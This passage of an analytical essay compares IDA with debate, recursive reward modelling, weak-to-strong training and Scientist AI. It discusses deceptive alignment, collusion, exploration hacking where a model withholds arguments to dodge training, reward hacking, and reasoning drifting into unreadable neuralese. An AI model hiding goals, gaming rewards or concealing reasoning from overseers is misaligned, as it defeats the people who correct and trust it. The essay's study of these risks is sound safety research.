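| AI systems collude | Not vulnerable | AIs working on different subtasks may collude |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | Not vulnerable | The problem comes from pretraining, which IDA doesn't use |
| Judging a task isn't much easier than doing it | Not vulnerable | The question doesn't arise in IDA |
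| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | Vulnerable | The models are still neural networks and may generalise in unexpected ways |

The marks for deception and collusion contradict the explanations. In their discussion, Dung and Mai again write that early deceptive alignment may be a problem for every technique except debate and Scientist AI, so it may be a problem for IDA too. The version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has the same contradiction.

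The text is more convincing than the table. Nothing in the imitation loss prevents M from hiding a goal, and H consults many copies of M, which would all share that goal. With the table corrected on these two points, IDA is vulnerable to four of the seven failure modes.

The mark for emergent misalignment is doubtful too. Dung and Mai cite evidence that emergent misalignment comes from "evil" personas that models pick up in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text. Dung and Mai assume that IDA would skip this stage and train a model from scratch. That fits the 2018 experiments, where M began by answering at random. But a team that wanted to compete today would almost certainly start from a pretrained model, because otherwise H would have to teach M language and general knowledge through the loop. Its IDA system would then inherit the personas and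 any other faults of the base model. A team could avoid pretraining for safety, but this would delay IDA further.

A pretrained version of IDA would therefore be vulnerable to five of the seven, the same number as debate and as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on people's ratings. If the team distilled by approval, it would also rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce, which makes six. These totals are only a rough guide, because Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and a simple count treats a high price the same as a hidden goal. But most of IDA's apparent advantage comes from two marks that contradict the text and from a way of building it that a competitive team would be unlikely to choose.

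Dangerous generalisation is the failure mode closest to inner misalignment in general. In the table, every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to it.

### Debate and recursive reward modelling

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. Dung and Mai judge that debate is not vulnerable to early deceptive alignment, because mathematical results show that honest strategies win. But those results apply to debaters who play well, and training may not produce them.

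In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about "exploration hacking", where a misaligned model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. For example, the model might hold back a good objection that it doesn't want people to know about. They therefore require an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up high rewards. They don't yet know how to get this evidence, but they think this is a better-defined problem than detecting scheming, because developers can compare a model's performance with a clear objective.

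Imitative IDA has an advantage here because Amp(M) supplies good answers for M to learn, and if M didn't learn them, this would show up as a higher loss. Approval-based IDA lacks this protection, since M itself has to find answers that H would approve of.

A debater could also behave honestly in training and then differently in use. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues would keep training the system while people use it, with every answer or action subject to debate. This is enough only where a few bad actions can't do much damage. Their example is an AI researcher that works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends out a paper and is then reset. They conclude that the argument for safety is not strong with current techniques. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that evidence on debate was still mainly theoretical in September 2026. It calls it premature to rank debate,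 recursive reward modelling and step-by-step grading for agents in commercial use.

Recursive reward modelling is closer to IDA. Developers train a reward model to predict a person's judgments, train an agent to earn high rewards from it, and let that agent help the person judge the next agent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result as a series of increasingly capable reward models that train increasingly powerful systems. Hubinger treats recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification in which reward modelling is the distillation step.

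It looks more exposed to inner misalignment than imitative IDA. Each round produces an agent and a reward model, so after six rounds inspectors could have 12 networks to examine instead of six. The agents learn from rewards that can extend over many steps, and Hubinger warns that agents with different long-term aims could compete for control of the final output. In return, developers get a system that can learn strategies no person would have demonstrated.

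### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples for a stronger model that already has most of its abilities from pretraining. The hope is that the stronger model will learn what the supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. Dung and Mai think this may be the most efficient way to align very capable systems with current methods, so it would be ready much sooner than IDA. They also consider it vulnerable to both deceptive alignment and dangerous generalisation. The stronger model may have a wrong goal before the supervisor labels anything, and the supervisor is less able to notice because it is weaker by design.

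Progress on the method has been quick but patchy. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. The score was the percentage of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability that the training closed. Anthropic reports that two human researchers reached 23% in seven days on a pair of small Qwen models, and that the agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The Decoder reported that the gain vanished on a production model. The score also measures only how much ability the training brings out, so a model could score 100% and still have the wrong goal.

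Other researchers have looked at risks more directly. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures "blind-spot deception", in which the strong model is confidently wrong on questions where the weak one is unsure. An honest model can also make this error, despite the name. *When Agents Collude* (2026) is closer to an inner alignment test. A weaker model trained for honesty supervises a stronger one on the stronger model's own attempts, and the researchers look for harmful actions, false reports and lies that persist under questioning. IDA would have to pass a similar test in every round, though with a smaller gap between the two models.

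### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the only one of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai judge to be free of both deceptive alignment and dangerous generalisation. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio helps to lead. Its main component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals for how people use the estimates. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without adopting their aims. Developers never reward it for the consequences of its answers. If a task needs an agent, separate code that people can audit takes the actions, and the predictor blocks any that seem too dangerous.

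Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They group all possible predictors by how far they fall short of the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share. Then

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

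The assumption about C seems the weaker of the two. A single search process inside the network could produce many coordinated errors, and if training favours networks with such a process, C could be very large. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser hidden in the network's weights remains a concern, but argue that it would have to either show up in the predictor's written explanations or make the kind of coordinated errors that training penalises. However, the predictor might make errors only on important questions that don't appear in training.

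Scientist AI has the best theoretical case on inner alignment, but it has not solved the problem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The case doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

Scientist AI could also be late for other reasons. Dung and Mai expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the method requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Bengio thinks the method need not cost more and that his team can turn the predictor into a capable agent. Critics reply that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist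 AI may arrive too late to matter.

### Is IDA worse off?

Inner misalignment probably doesn't delay IDA much more than other methods, and it may delay IDA less than some of them. Imitative IDA looks easier to check than recursive reward modelling because it has fewer networks to inspect and doesn't need to reward long-term results. It also has a stronger overseer than weak-to-strong training. Debate has the same unsolved problem of confirming that training produced the behaviour the theory requires. Approval-based IDA, which Christiano prefers, loses part of the advantage over recursive reward modelling and gives M an incentive to mislead H.

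IDA looks worse than a scheme that needs only one training run, because undetected faults can accumulate over its rounds and H would need much more reliable inspections to compensate. But a single run supervised by people alone doesn't solve the problem IDA is meant to solve, and most schemes that try to solve it also rely on other models. Scientist AI might have a much smaller inner alignment problem, which would be a good reason to prefer it if LawZero's experiments supported its assumptions. Until then, inner misalignment is a good reason to expect IDA to be late, but not to choose one of its rivals. A delay specific to IDA is more likely to come from the overhead of having people split up tasks, which Dung and Mai count against IDA but not against debate or weak-to-strong training.

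## What could a human with a great deal of time do?

Having people split up tasks is worth the extra work only if the pieces add up to something valuable. Supporters of IDA usually say they add up to whatever a human could do with a great deal of time. That could mean one person thinking for centuries, many people who each think briefly, or a model that imitates one or the other. An argument that holds for one of these often fails for the others.

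### One long life, many short ones, or a copy

A person who worked on a problem for centuries without ageing or losing interest would remember which approaches had failed the year before. She could learn a new subject when the problem called for it. After ten years in a branch of mathematics, she could often tell that an idea was hopeless before she could say why.

No one in HCH has a great deal of time. Each person starts with the knowledge and skills that H has today and works for only an hour. HCH makes up for this by using many workers, and the ten-question example reaches 556 working years in six rounds. But workers can pass on only what they can write down. Notes can replace memory fairly well. It is much less clear that they can replace skill or intuition, because people often can't write down how they do what they are good at.

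A model that imitates H or HCH loses a little more through copying errors. It may also gain something, because its pretraining covers many subjects that H has never studied.

A commenter on Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* asked whether IDA could reproduce creative insight, where someone thinks about a problem for hours or years and a solution suddenly appears. The thinker has probably been building and testing different ways of looking at the problem. But people can't observe how they do this, so H wouldn't know which subquestions to delegate. Translation raises the same difficulty, since a good translator relies on what they have absorbed over years of exposure to a language, and nobody can pass that on in an hour.

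Christiano had already said that copying human expertise raises different problems from the ones he was working on, and that he didn't think all of them had clean answers. A participant in the thread replied that a method meant to be competitive should at least match small variations on itself. If a less careful team ran IDA with bigger pieces, so that each worker could use that expertise, its system might do better.

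Christiano wants to keep the pieces small for safety. He thinks that people who can receive arbitrarily complicated inputs are likely to behave badly on some of them, so he would restrict H to a set of inputs where H can handle every one sensibly. Smaller pieces make each worker more reliable but lose more of what a long stretch of thought provides. One reason he thought his approach might fail is that some important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split up safely.

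### Universality

Christiano's hope that short pieces are enough rests on an idea he calls universality. A pocket calculator can do only the sums its makers built in, but even a very simple programmable computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Reasoners may have a similar threshold, above which enough well-organised deliberation could reach any conclusion that any other reasoner could reach, although perhaps very slowly. Extra time doesn't help much below the threshold. A dog, for example, would not discover algebra even in a thousand years. IDA needs a person with only an hour to be above the threshold, which is a stronger claim than saying that a person with a lifetime is above it.

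Christiano calls the opposite of universality an obstruction, meaning a level of ability that no amount of amplification can get past. For example, calculus would be an obstruction if one-hour workers could never organise themselves to understand it.

Universality also matters for safety. If M has learned something that H and the older assistants can't understand, it could use that knowledge in a plan they wouldn't recognise as harmful. Christiano therefore tried to define what it would mean for an overseer to know everything useful that a given computation knows. Suppose the overseer and the computation each estimate some quantity, and you hear both estimates. The overseer "dominates" the computation if you would always adopt the overseer's estimate, whatever else you learned about the two sets of estimates. An overseer is universal if it dominates any computation when given somewhat more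 resources than that computation.

If H's team dominates M in this sense, we have no reason to expect M to trick the team, though M could still succeed by luck. Whether the team dominates M depends on who is judging. A system that relies on Alice's knowledge can't be universal from the point of view of somebody who knows things that Alice doesn't.

The definition is demanding. One of Christiano's examples is a program that has worked out some laws of physics from data and uses them to simulate, atom by atom, a room where two people, Alice and Bob, are talking. The program in some sense has information about what Alice believes, although it stores only the positions of atoms. To dominate the program, HCH would have to find hypotheses that connect atoms to people and test them against what else it knows about the room. Christiano called the definition preliminary, and he didn't think any of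 the practical systems he listed would be universal without additional mechanisms.

### What the proofs about HCH assume

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they take to solve, offers a more exact way to ask how far HCH can reach. In 2020 Hubinger worked out which classes of problem different alignment schemes could solve under ideal conditions. He made three assumptions:

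- H can solve any problem in the class P, and nothing harder. These are the problems for which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube.
- Models can be arbitrarily powerful, and training always finds the best possible one.
- H can consult the model during training and get an answer at once.

A scheme "accesses" a class if H has some strategy that makes the perfectly trained model right about every problem in it. Hubinger first proved that IDA accesses PSPACE, then improved the result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which gives this list:

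| Class | Problems it contains | Schemes known to access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in a polynomial number of steps | Plain imitation of H |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | A computer can solve them in an exponential number of steps | Imitative IDA with weak HCH; approval-based IDA; recursive reward modelling; market making |
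| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in an exponential number of steps | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | A computer can solve them in some finite time | Imitative IDA with strong HCH; market making with pointers |

In market making, one model predicts what H will end up believing, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. In weak HCH, people exchange only messages short enough to read. In strong HCH, a message can also contain pointers, labels that stand for texts of any length. H can pass on a pointer to a million-page text without reading the text, or look up just one line of it. All the results are lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to do more than the table shows.

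The proof for weak HCH is fairly simple. Suppose H wants to know the result of a program that runs for 2^100 steps on a simple computer with a long tape of symbols. H asks M what state the computer is in at the last step. To answer a question about any step i, H asks M for the computer's state at step i − 1, the symbol it was reading and the symbols on either side. H then applies one rule from the program and writes down the result. H can answer questions about step 0 without help. The step number has at most 31 digits, so H can easily read and write it. Hubinger's earlier proof reached only PSPACE because each question had to include a copy of the whole tape.

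Nobody could run this procedure by following the questions down through 2^100 steps. The proof assumes an M whose answers already agree with each other at every step, and training a real M to that standard would be impossible for large problems. One reader of Hubinger's first set of proofs concluded that if no physical machine can reach the ideal limit of IDA, then arguments that the limit is safe are of little use for judging the machines people could build. Hubinger agreed with the gist but didn't think it was necessarily bad news, since researchers could also look for guarantees that hold for imperfectly trained models.

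The assumption about H is also imprecise. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in the same discussion that people can solve small instances of problems thought to lie outside P, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have a fixed amount of time and patience.

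The way H answers the questions limits the result further. H acts as a clerk, applying one rule and passing on a symbol without knowing what the program is for. The proof therefore shows that HCH could carry out any calculation for which somebody already has a program. It gives no reason to think that the people in HCH would find the right program or understand what it does.

An entry that won $3,000 of Christiano's prize money turned this into a safety objection. If a system of small workers can run any program, a suitable input could make it run a harmful one without any individual worker seeing anything suspicious. The entry compares this to a known attack on computers, in which the attacker makes the machine run pieces of its existing code in a new order instead of adding code. Showing each worker less could make such an attack harder to notice.

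### Can short-lived workers reach a deep idea?

Yudkowsky's main doubt about decomposition concerns these clerks. In 2018 he asked how clerks who live for one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing it in full. He supposed that each clerk starts the day knowing only arithmetic and is clever enough to get to algebra by the end of it. He picked this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it in a design. He could see the clerks producing it only by operating a machine that did the thinking and that they did not understand.

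If that is how they produce it, their good intentions are no protection. A person's values can affect only what that person understands, and workers who don't know what Hessian-free optimisation is can't tell whether the system is using it for good or ill. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese letters by following rules for manipulating symbols. The man has no influence over what his replies say.

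Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and that people might combine well-meaning workers in ways that add ability without adding those kinds of optimisation. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. But he thought that people, even people with little time, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He described the disagreement as being about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and proposed testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

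The history of science supports universality for people who have decades to think, but it is much weaker evidence for people who have an hour. Every idea humanity has came from people with ordinary lifespans who left notes for each other, but they usually spent years learning a subject before they added to it. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But developers can't easily give H more time, because M learns from examples of H at work. The algorithmic puzzles of 2018 each needed 6,000 to 24,000 human answers. If IDA needed as many, the answers would take 3 to 12 working years at an hour each, or 500 to 2,000 years at a month each. A large project could hire thousands of people to do this work, but it would have to trust them all.

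### Bureaucracy without politics

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised HCH in what he called an intentionally one-sided rant. He argued that HCH is an infinite bureaucracy, and that people already know how badly bureaucracies think. Defenders of HCH usually say that its workers all want to help and don't engage in office politics, but Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are also decent people who are trying to help. In his view, organisations do badly mainly because coordination is difficult and problems are hard to divide into parts that people can work on separately.

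Wentworth's everyday example is a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and both have every reason to cooperate. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two would together. Many people would pay for a general way of closing this gap, but nobody has found one.

An engineer who commented on the rant gave a similar account of product design. Ten people can design a better product than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change the software, and somebody has to know enough about both to see that. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

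Wentworth also described how an HCH full of honest people could go wrong. Somewhere far down the tree, a worker ignores the question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, and argues for it. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker up passes it on, whether or not it is correct. A tree with ten subquestions per person and six levels below the top has 1,111,111 workers. If one in 100,000 wrote such a message, there would be about eleven messages, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top.

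Wei Dai doubted that experience with real organisations carries over. He argued that economists mostly trace the costs of organising work to people having different interests, so a system of copies with the same interests might avoid most of those costs. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another participant supported Wentworth with a story from the pandemic. He lived in a shared house whose members trusted each other completely, yet they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could safely do. They solved this by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The price helped because nobody could easily tell what an activity was worth to someone else. HCH would have this problem too, though with far more labour to spend on it.

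Shah made a better argument for HCH by pointing out that its workers are copies. A company that wants its staff to follow an elaborate procedure has to train every one of them. Developers of IDA could work out a procedure once and have every copy follow it, so they could use a much more sophisticated one. Wentworth accepted this and added that if HCH depends on such procedures, its supporters ought to make them central to their proposals and test them on people first. He was less impressed by Shah's other suggestion, that HCH might benefit from being unimaginably large, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

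Wentworth's evidence is good reason to doubt that HCH can do everything a patient person can, but it is weaker evidence that a single person can do everything HCH can. He agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide up work very well, and said he would be much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. He objects that IDA needs decomposition to work for nearly every task and for the subtasks inside it, so one subproblem that doesn't decompose well can ruin the result.

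### Learning that changes the learner

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why a model might fail to imitate even one person with a great deal of time. People's brains change when they study a subject for years, but a model that imitates them has fixed parameters once its training ends. Byrnes thinks that today's language models can imitate a person as he is now, and the same person after a month of studying category theory. But he argues that they can't imitate the month of learning itself in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

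Byrnes's example is a program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps of training. Developers could train a second network to predict its moves and then freeze that network's parameters. To keep imitating the program as it learns, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effects of a million changes to the program's parameters using only its own temporary activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do that, but Byrnes thinks a real one has no chance.

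Byrnes also uses a thought experiment to argue that the obvious fix, letting the model take notes, wouldn't work. A language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, then given a linear algebra textbook. He predicts that it wouldn't be able to build on the book's ideas. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of processing steps for each word it produces. Its own notes wouldn't help, because it would read them with the same parameters and understand them no better than the book. He compares this to giving a man from 30,000 BC a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man would need years of study before he could use the books.

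One commenter replied that the notes get around the limit on steps. A model can write an explanation suited to how it processes text, so that it takes in the idea more quickly next time, and training could reward it for doing this well. He agreed that this might be messy and very inefficient, but pointed out that people also took a long time to develop linear algebra. Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment. Another commenter mentioned February 2026 work by the company Sakana AI, which trained a network to turn a document directly into changes to a model's parameters. Byrnes thought the idea was good but didn't count it as open-ended learning.

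This argument is much stronger against the plan of imitating one long-lived person than against IDA. In IDA, M imitates only an hour of H's work at a time, and H's brain doesn't change much in an hour. Developers also retrain M in every round, so its parameters do change. Byrnes allows that a loop of collecting data and retraining might amount to real continual learning, but he would then credit the loop rather than imitation.

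However, a new idea has to appear in one of Amp(M)'s answers before M can learn it, and H hasn't learned anything since the previous round. If M's answers start to depend on a new branch of mathematics, H has an hour to make sense of them. Developers could let H study the new mathematics between rounds, with M as a tutor. This seems sensible and would restore some of what HCH loses, but H would learn at human speed. Six months of study would use up most or all of the current lead over open-weight models.

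### The stock market example

The stock price example from the 2020 exchange, in which a narrow predictor beats a person with unlimited patience, shows a different limit.

A person with enough time could train the predictor by hand. Suppose it has a million parameters and its developers train it on ten million past prices. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per price, or 60 trillion in total. One person doing an operation every second would need 1.9 million years without sleep. In the ten-question example, with perfect distillation, M would be equivalent to that much work after 11 rounds.

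H would use a computer instead and have the same forecasts within minutes. Either way, H ends up with a million fitted numbers that work and nobody can explain. This is tolerable for share prices, because H can check the forecasts against the next day's prices. It is more worrying if the same system also advises on questions whose answers H won't learn for ten years, if ever. Christiano's definition of universality covers this case and sets a high standard. If a program's hidden rules of thumb have a good enough record for us to trust them, a universal overseer has to understand everything they imply and can't ignore them.

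So HCH may well be able to match a narrow system's performance without matching its knowledge. If so, the gap the 2020 commenter described between a patient human and the best possible predictor is partly due to limits on what H can safely use.

### Trials with people

Christiano's own experiments of 2018 couldn't settle how far people can decompose their work, because a program did the splitting.

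Ought, a research nonprofit, tried it with people around 2019. It gave teams problems from Project Euler, mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a short program. Each participant worked for a few minutes, recorded their thoughts in a shared document and handed it to the next person. A participant told Wentworth that the document was mostly useless. People spent their time catching up with it, often repeated each other's work, and made little lasting progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem alone in their few minutes.

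Shah had predicted something like this. For one of the harder problems, he expected the team to need more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 250 hours, which would take 1,500 people working ten minutes each. He would have been much more optimistic if everyone had had 30 minutes. He also recalled that Ought had deliberately chosen hard cases to find where decomposition was weakest. The participants worked one after another rather than in a tree, with no practised procedure and no AI assistants. The trial is fair evidence that people can't improvise a good decomposition in a few minutes, but it doesn't show that the well-rehearsed copies Shah had in mind would fail.

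*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a larger test of divided work, in which 416 people judged 3,957 items in areas such as unsafe plans, deception, bias and factual accuracy. In one condition, a Gemini model split each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with this help.

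Help raised people's average accuracy slightly but, worryingly, made them less accurate on the items that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone. They got 36.2% of those items right without help and 21.8% with it, or roughly 520 items against 315. On the items that Gemini got right, help raised their accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. With help, they also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans, 84.9% instead of 89.7%. A different kind of help, in which a Claude model offered three possible answers, lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on a test about lying and by 26.3 points on one about facts.

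The roles are the reverse of those in IDA, where H splits the task. The Gemini model also left people little to do, since on one dataset it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The comparison was not a controlled trial, so it can't prove that the help caused the change. Still, IDA relies on H to notice when an assistant's answer to a subquestion is wrong, and these people noticed less when most of the answers were already filled in. But on the bias questions, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points, so the value of dividing the work seems to vary a lot with the task.

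### Why proofs are easier to divide

Wentworth was more optimistic about mathematics, which shows what makes intellectual work easy to divide. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, in several hundred journal articles.

A long proof like this consists of many smaller results, most of which rely on earlier ones. Once somebody has stated a small result precisely, another person or an AI system can work on it without knowing much about the rest of the project. But working out which results to aim for took decades, and the mathematicians who did it had years of training.

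A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, makes the work even easier to divide. Once the checker accepts a proof, other people can use the result without reading the proof or trusting its author. The checker rejects a persuasive but mistaken argument, like the messages passed up Wentworth's tree. It can't verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so someone who understands the subject still has to check that.

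People could also check their final answers on the Project Euler site. But Ought's participants had no way to judge the half-finished work they inherited, and no outline of a solution to follow. A team that rewrites a known proof for a proof checker can test unfinished work with the checker and use the known proof as an outline.

Few of the tasks that IDA is meant for come with a plan for dividing up the work and a program that checks the answers. For example, a person choosing between two transit system designs can ask one assistant about fares and another about building costs, but no earlier solution shows which questions to ask, and no program will reject a plausible but wrong forecast of bus ridership.

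## Do current training methods already work this way?

Companies that train AI to do long and difficult work rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. A model works on a problem at length, and developers then train it on the results. This looks a lot like amplification followed by distillation. If developers already run most of this process because it makes models more capable, a team that wanted an aligned version would have less to invent.

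### Long answers as amplification

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If it writes more steps, or makes several attempts and keeps the best, its answers get better but take more work to produce, much as H's answers do when H consults assistants.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how developers could build a loop on this. They would start with an ordinary language model such as GPT-4o, have it reason at length, and train a new model to give the same final answers without the reasoning. The new model would be more capable at the same running cost, and more capable still if it also reasoned at length. The essay leaves open whether this would work. The loop might soon stop producing better models, each new model might need many more parameters to absorb the results of its predecessor's reasoning,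 or engineers might spend years on unexpected obstacles.

Developers were already using a simpler method. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as "guess & check". In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

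When a model is trained on its own successful attempts, much of the amplification comes from the checker that identifies them. Suppose a model solves some problem in 20% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%. If a checker can pick out a right answer, the 16 attempts and the checker make a much stronger system than the model alone, and training on the successes moves the model towards that system. Without the checker, developers have 16 answers, about 13 of them wrong, and a vote won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

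"Distillation" can also mean something slightly different from what it means in IDA. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, and Hoogland notes that one with seven billion parameters beat GPT-4o on several hard mathematics benchmarks. These small models learned to write out long reasoning themselves, whereas distillation in IDA is supposed to make the long consultation unnecessary.

### Where the resemblance ends

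Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to give answers that pass a check, whereas IDA trains it to give the answers H would reach with help. Companies have therefore mostly accepted the danger of rewarding a model for results, which IDA was meant to avoid. A program that cheats to pass its tests earns the same reward as one that works, and a model that learns to exploit such rewards may then misbehave more broadly.

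Also, the case for trusting a model like R1 goes back only to a pretrained network and a checking program, not to a person, H. Employees may look at the results, but the model isn't learning to do what one of them would do with more help.

Current training also doesn't require the reasoning to resemble a person's, whereas HCH does. If training rewards a chain of thought only for its final answer, the steps can drift away from ordinary language. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* mentions models that mix English with Chinese or develop their own jargon. It also reports that a form of "neuralese recurrence" arrived in 2026, in which a model passes its intermediate results back through the network as lists of thousands of numbers instead of words. H couldn't read those lists and would have to judge only the final answer or rely on tools that interpret the model's internals.

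Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art system trained through IDA, and they blame the cost of having a person split up every task. They treat the person's role as essential, so a reasoning model that learns from its own long answers wouldn't count. They also point out that IDA assumes a model gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas companies now develop most abilities in pretraining and add alignment afterwards. A team therefore couldn't just add IDA to the end of the usual pipeline, as it can with RLHF, and would have to work out how to combine them.

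### Do models reason too poorly?

Wei Dai has suggested a different reason why companies don't use IDA. His impression was that language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written, reason too poorly for amplification to raise their abilities to arbitrary levels, so companies rely on verifiable rewards instead. He wondered whether this weakness comes from how people build and train the models or from human reasoning itself. If it comes from human reasoning, HCH was never going to work. He also raised the possibility that no reasoner can improve without limit just by repeating the loop.

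One person replied that the models have a fixable weakness, but that HCH would run into a separate limit, because thinking can't replace missing evidence. It also often takes far less effort to observe something than to work it out. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, however long the forecaster thinks. This seems right, and it matters for tasks like choosing a transit system, where the evidence takes years to arrive. It matters less for programming, where H or an assistant can run the code.

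The same person also thought Wei Dai had drawn too sharp a contrast, because much of the gain from verifiable rewards comes from having the model work something out slowly and then training it to do it faster, which is the central idea of IDA. Another participant agreed, but added that a model facing a huge number of possible approaches has to guess well which ones to try. Training on the checkable mathematics and code on the internet may teach this skill within the human range and somewhat beyond it, but the participant expected the method to stop producing gains eventually.

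Tests in 2025 gave Wei Dai's doubt some support. Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when each model had 256 attempts.

For example, suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 2% to 60% but lowers it on another from 1% to zero. With one attempt at each, the trained model does much better. With 256 attempts at each, the original model has a 99% chance of solving the first problem and a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves. This kind of training makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it did nothing else, the loop would soon run out of new successes to learn from.

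Models have improved too much since then for a low ceiling to be plausible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates as 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The newer estimates are very uncertain. The range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Companies also improved pretraining and other parts of their methods over this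 period, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the loop.

METR's definition of a long task is also relevant to IDA. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or models could share them. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Dividing work into one-hour slices works badly for such tasks, yet models have become much better at them without a person splitting them up. Companies therefore have less commercial reason to develop the human part of IDA than they might have had in 2018.

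These scores may overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in the companies' own messy research work. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. One would expect this if training had relied heavily on automatic checks, and IDA is meant for work that such checks can't judge.

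### How much does the distilled model keep?

IDA depends on the fast model keeping much of what the slow system can do. AlphaGo Zero provides a clear measurement. After 40 days and 29 million games of training, the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 when it used search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Its network alone, picking moves without search, was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. By the standard rating formula, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 210,000 against the same network with search. (The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, but the gap is clearly enormous.)

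Forethought explains that training levelled off there because the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices. Search still added a great deal of ability, but distillation couldn't transfer any more of it to the network. The ten-question calculation assumes perfect copying, so it leaves this limit out. If IDA reached the same point, H would still do much better with assistants than without them, but the next generation of assistants would be no better than the last.

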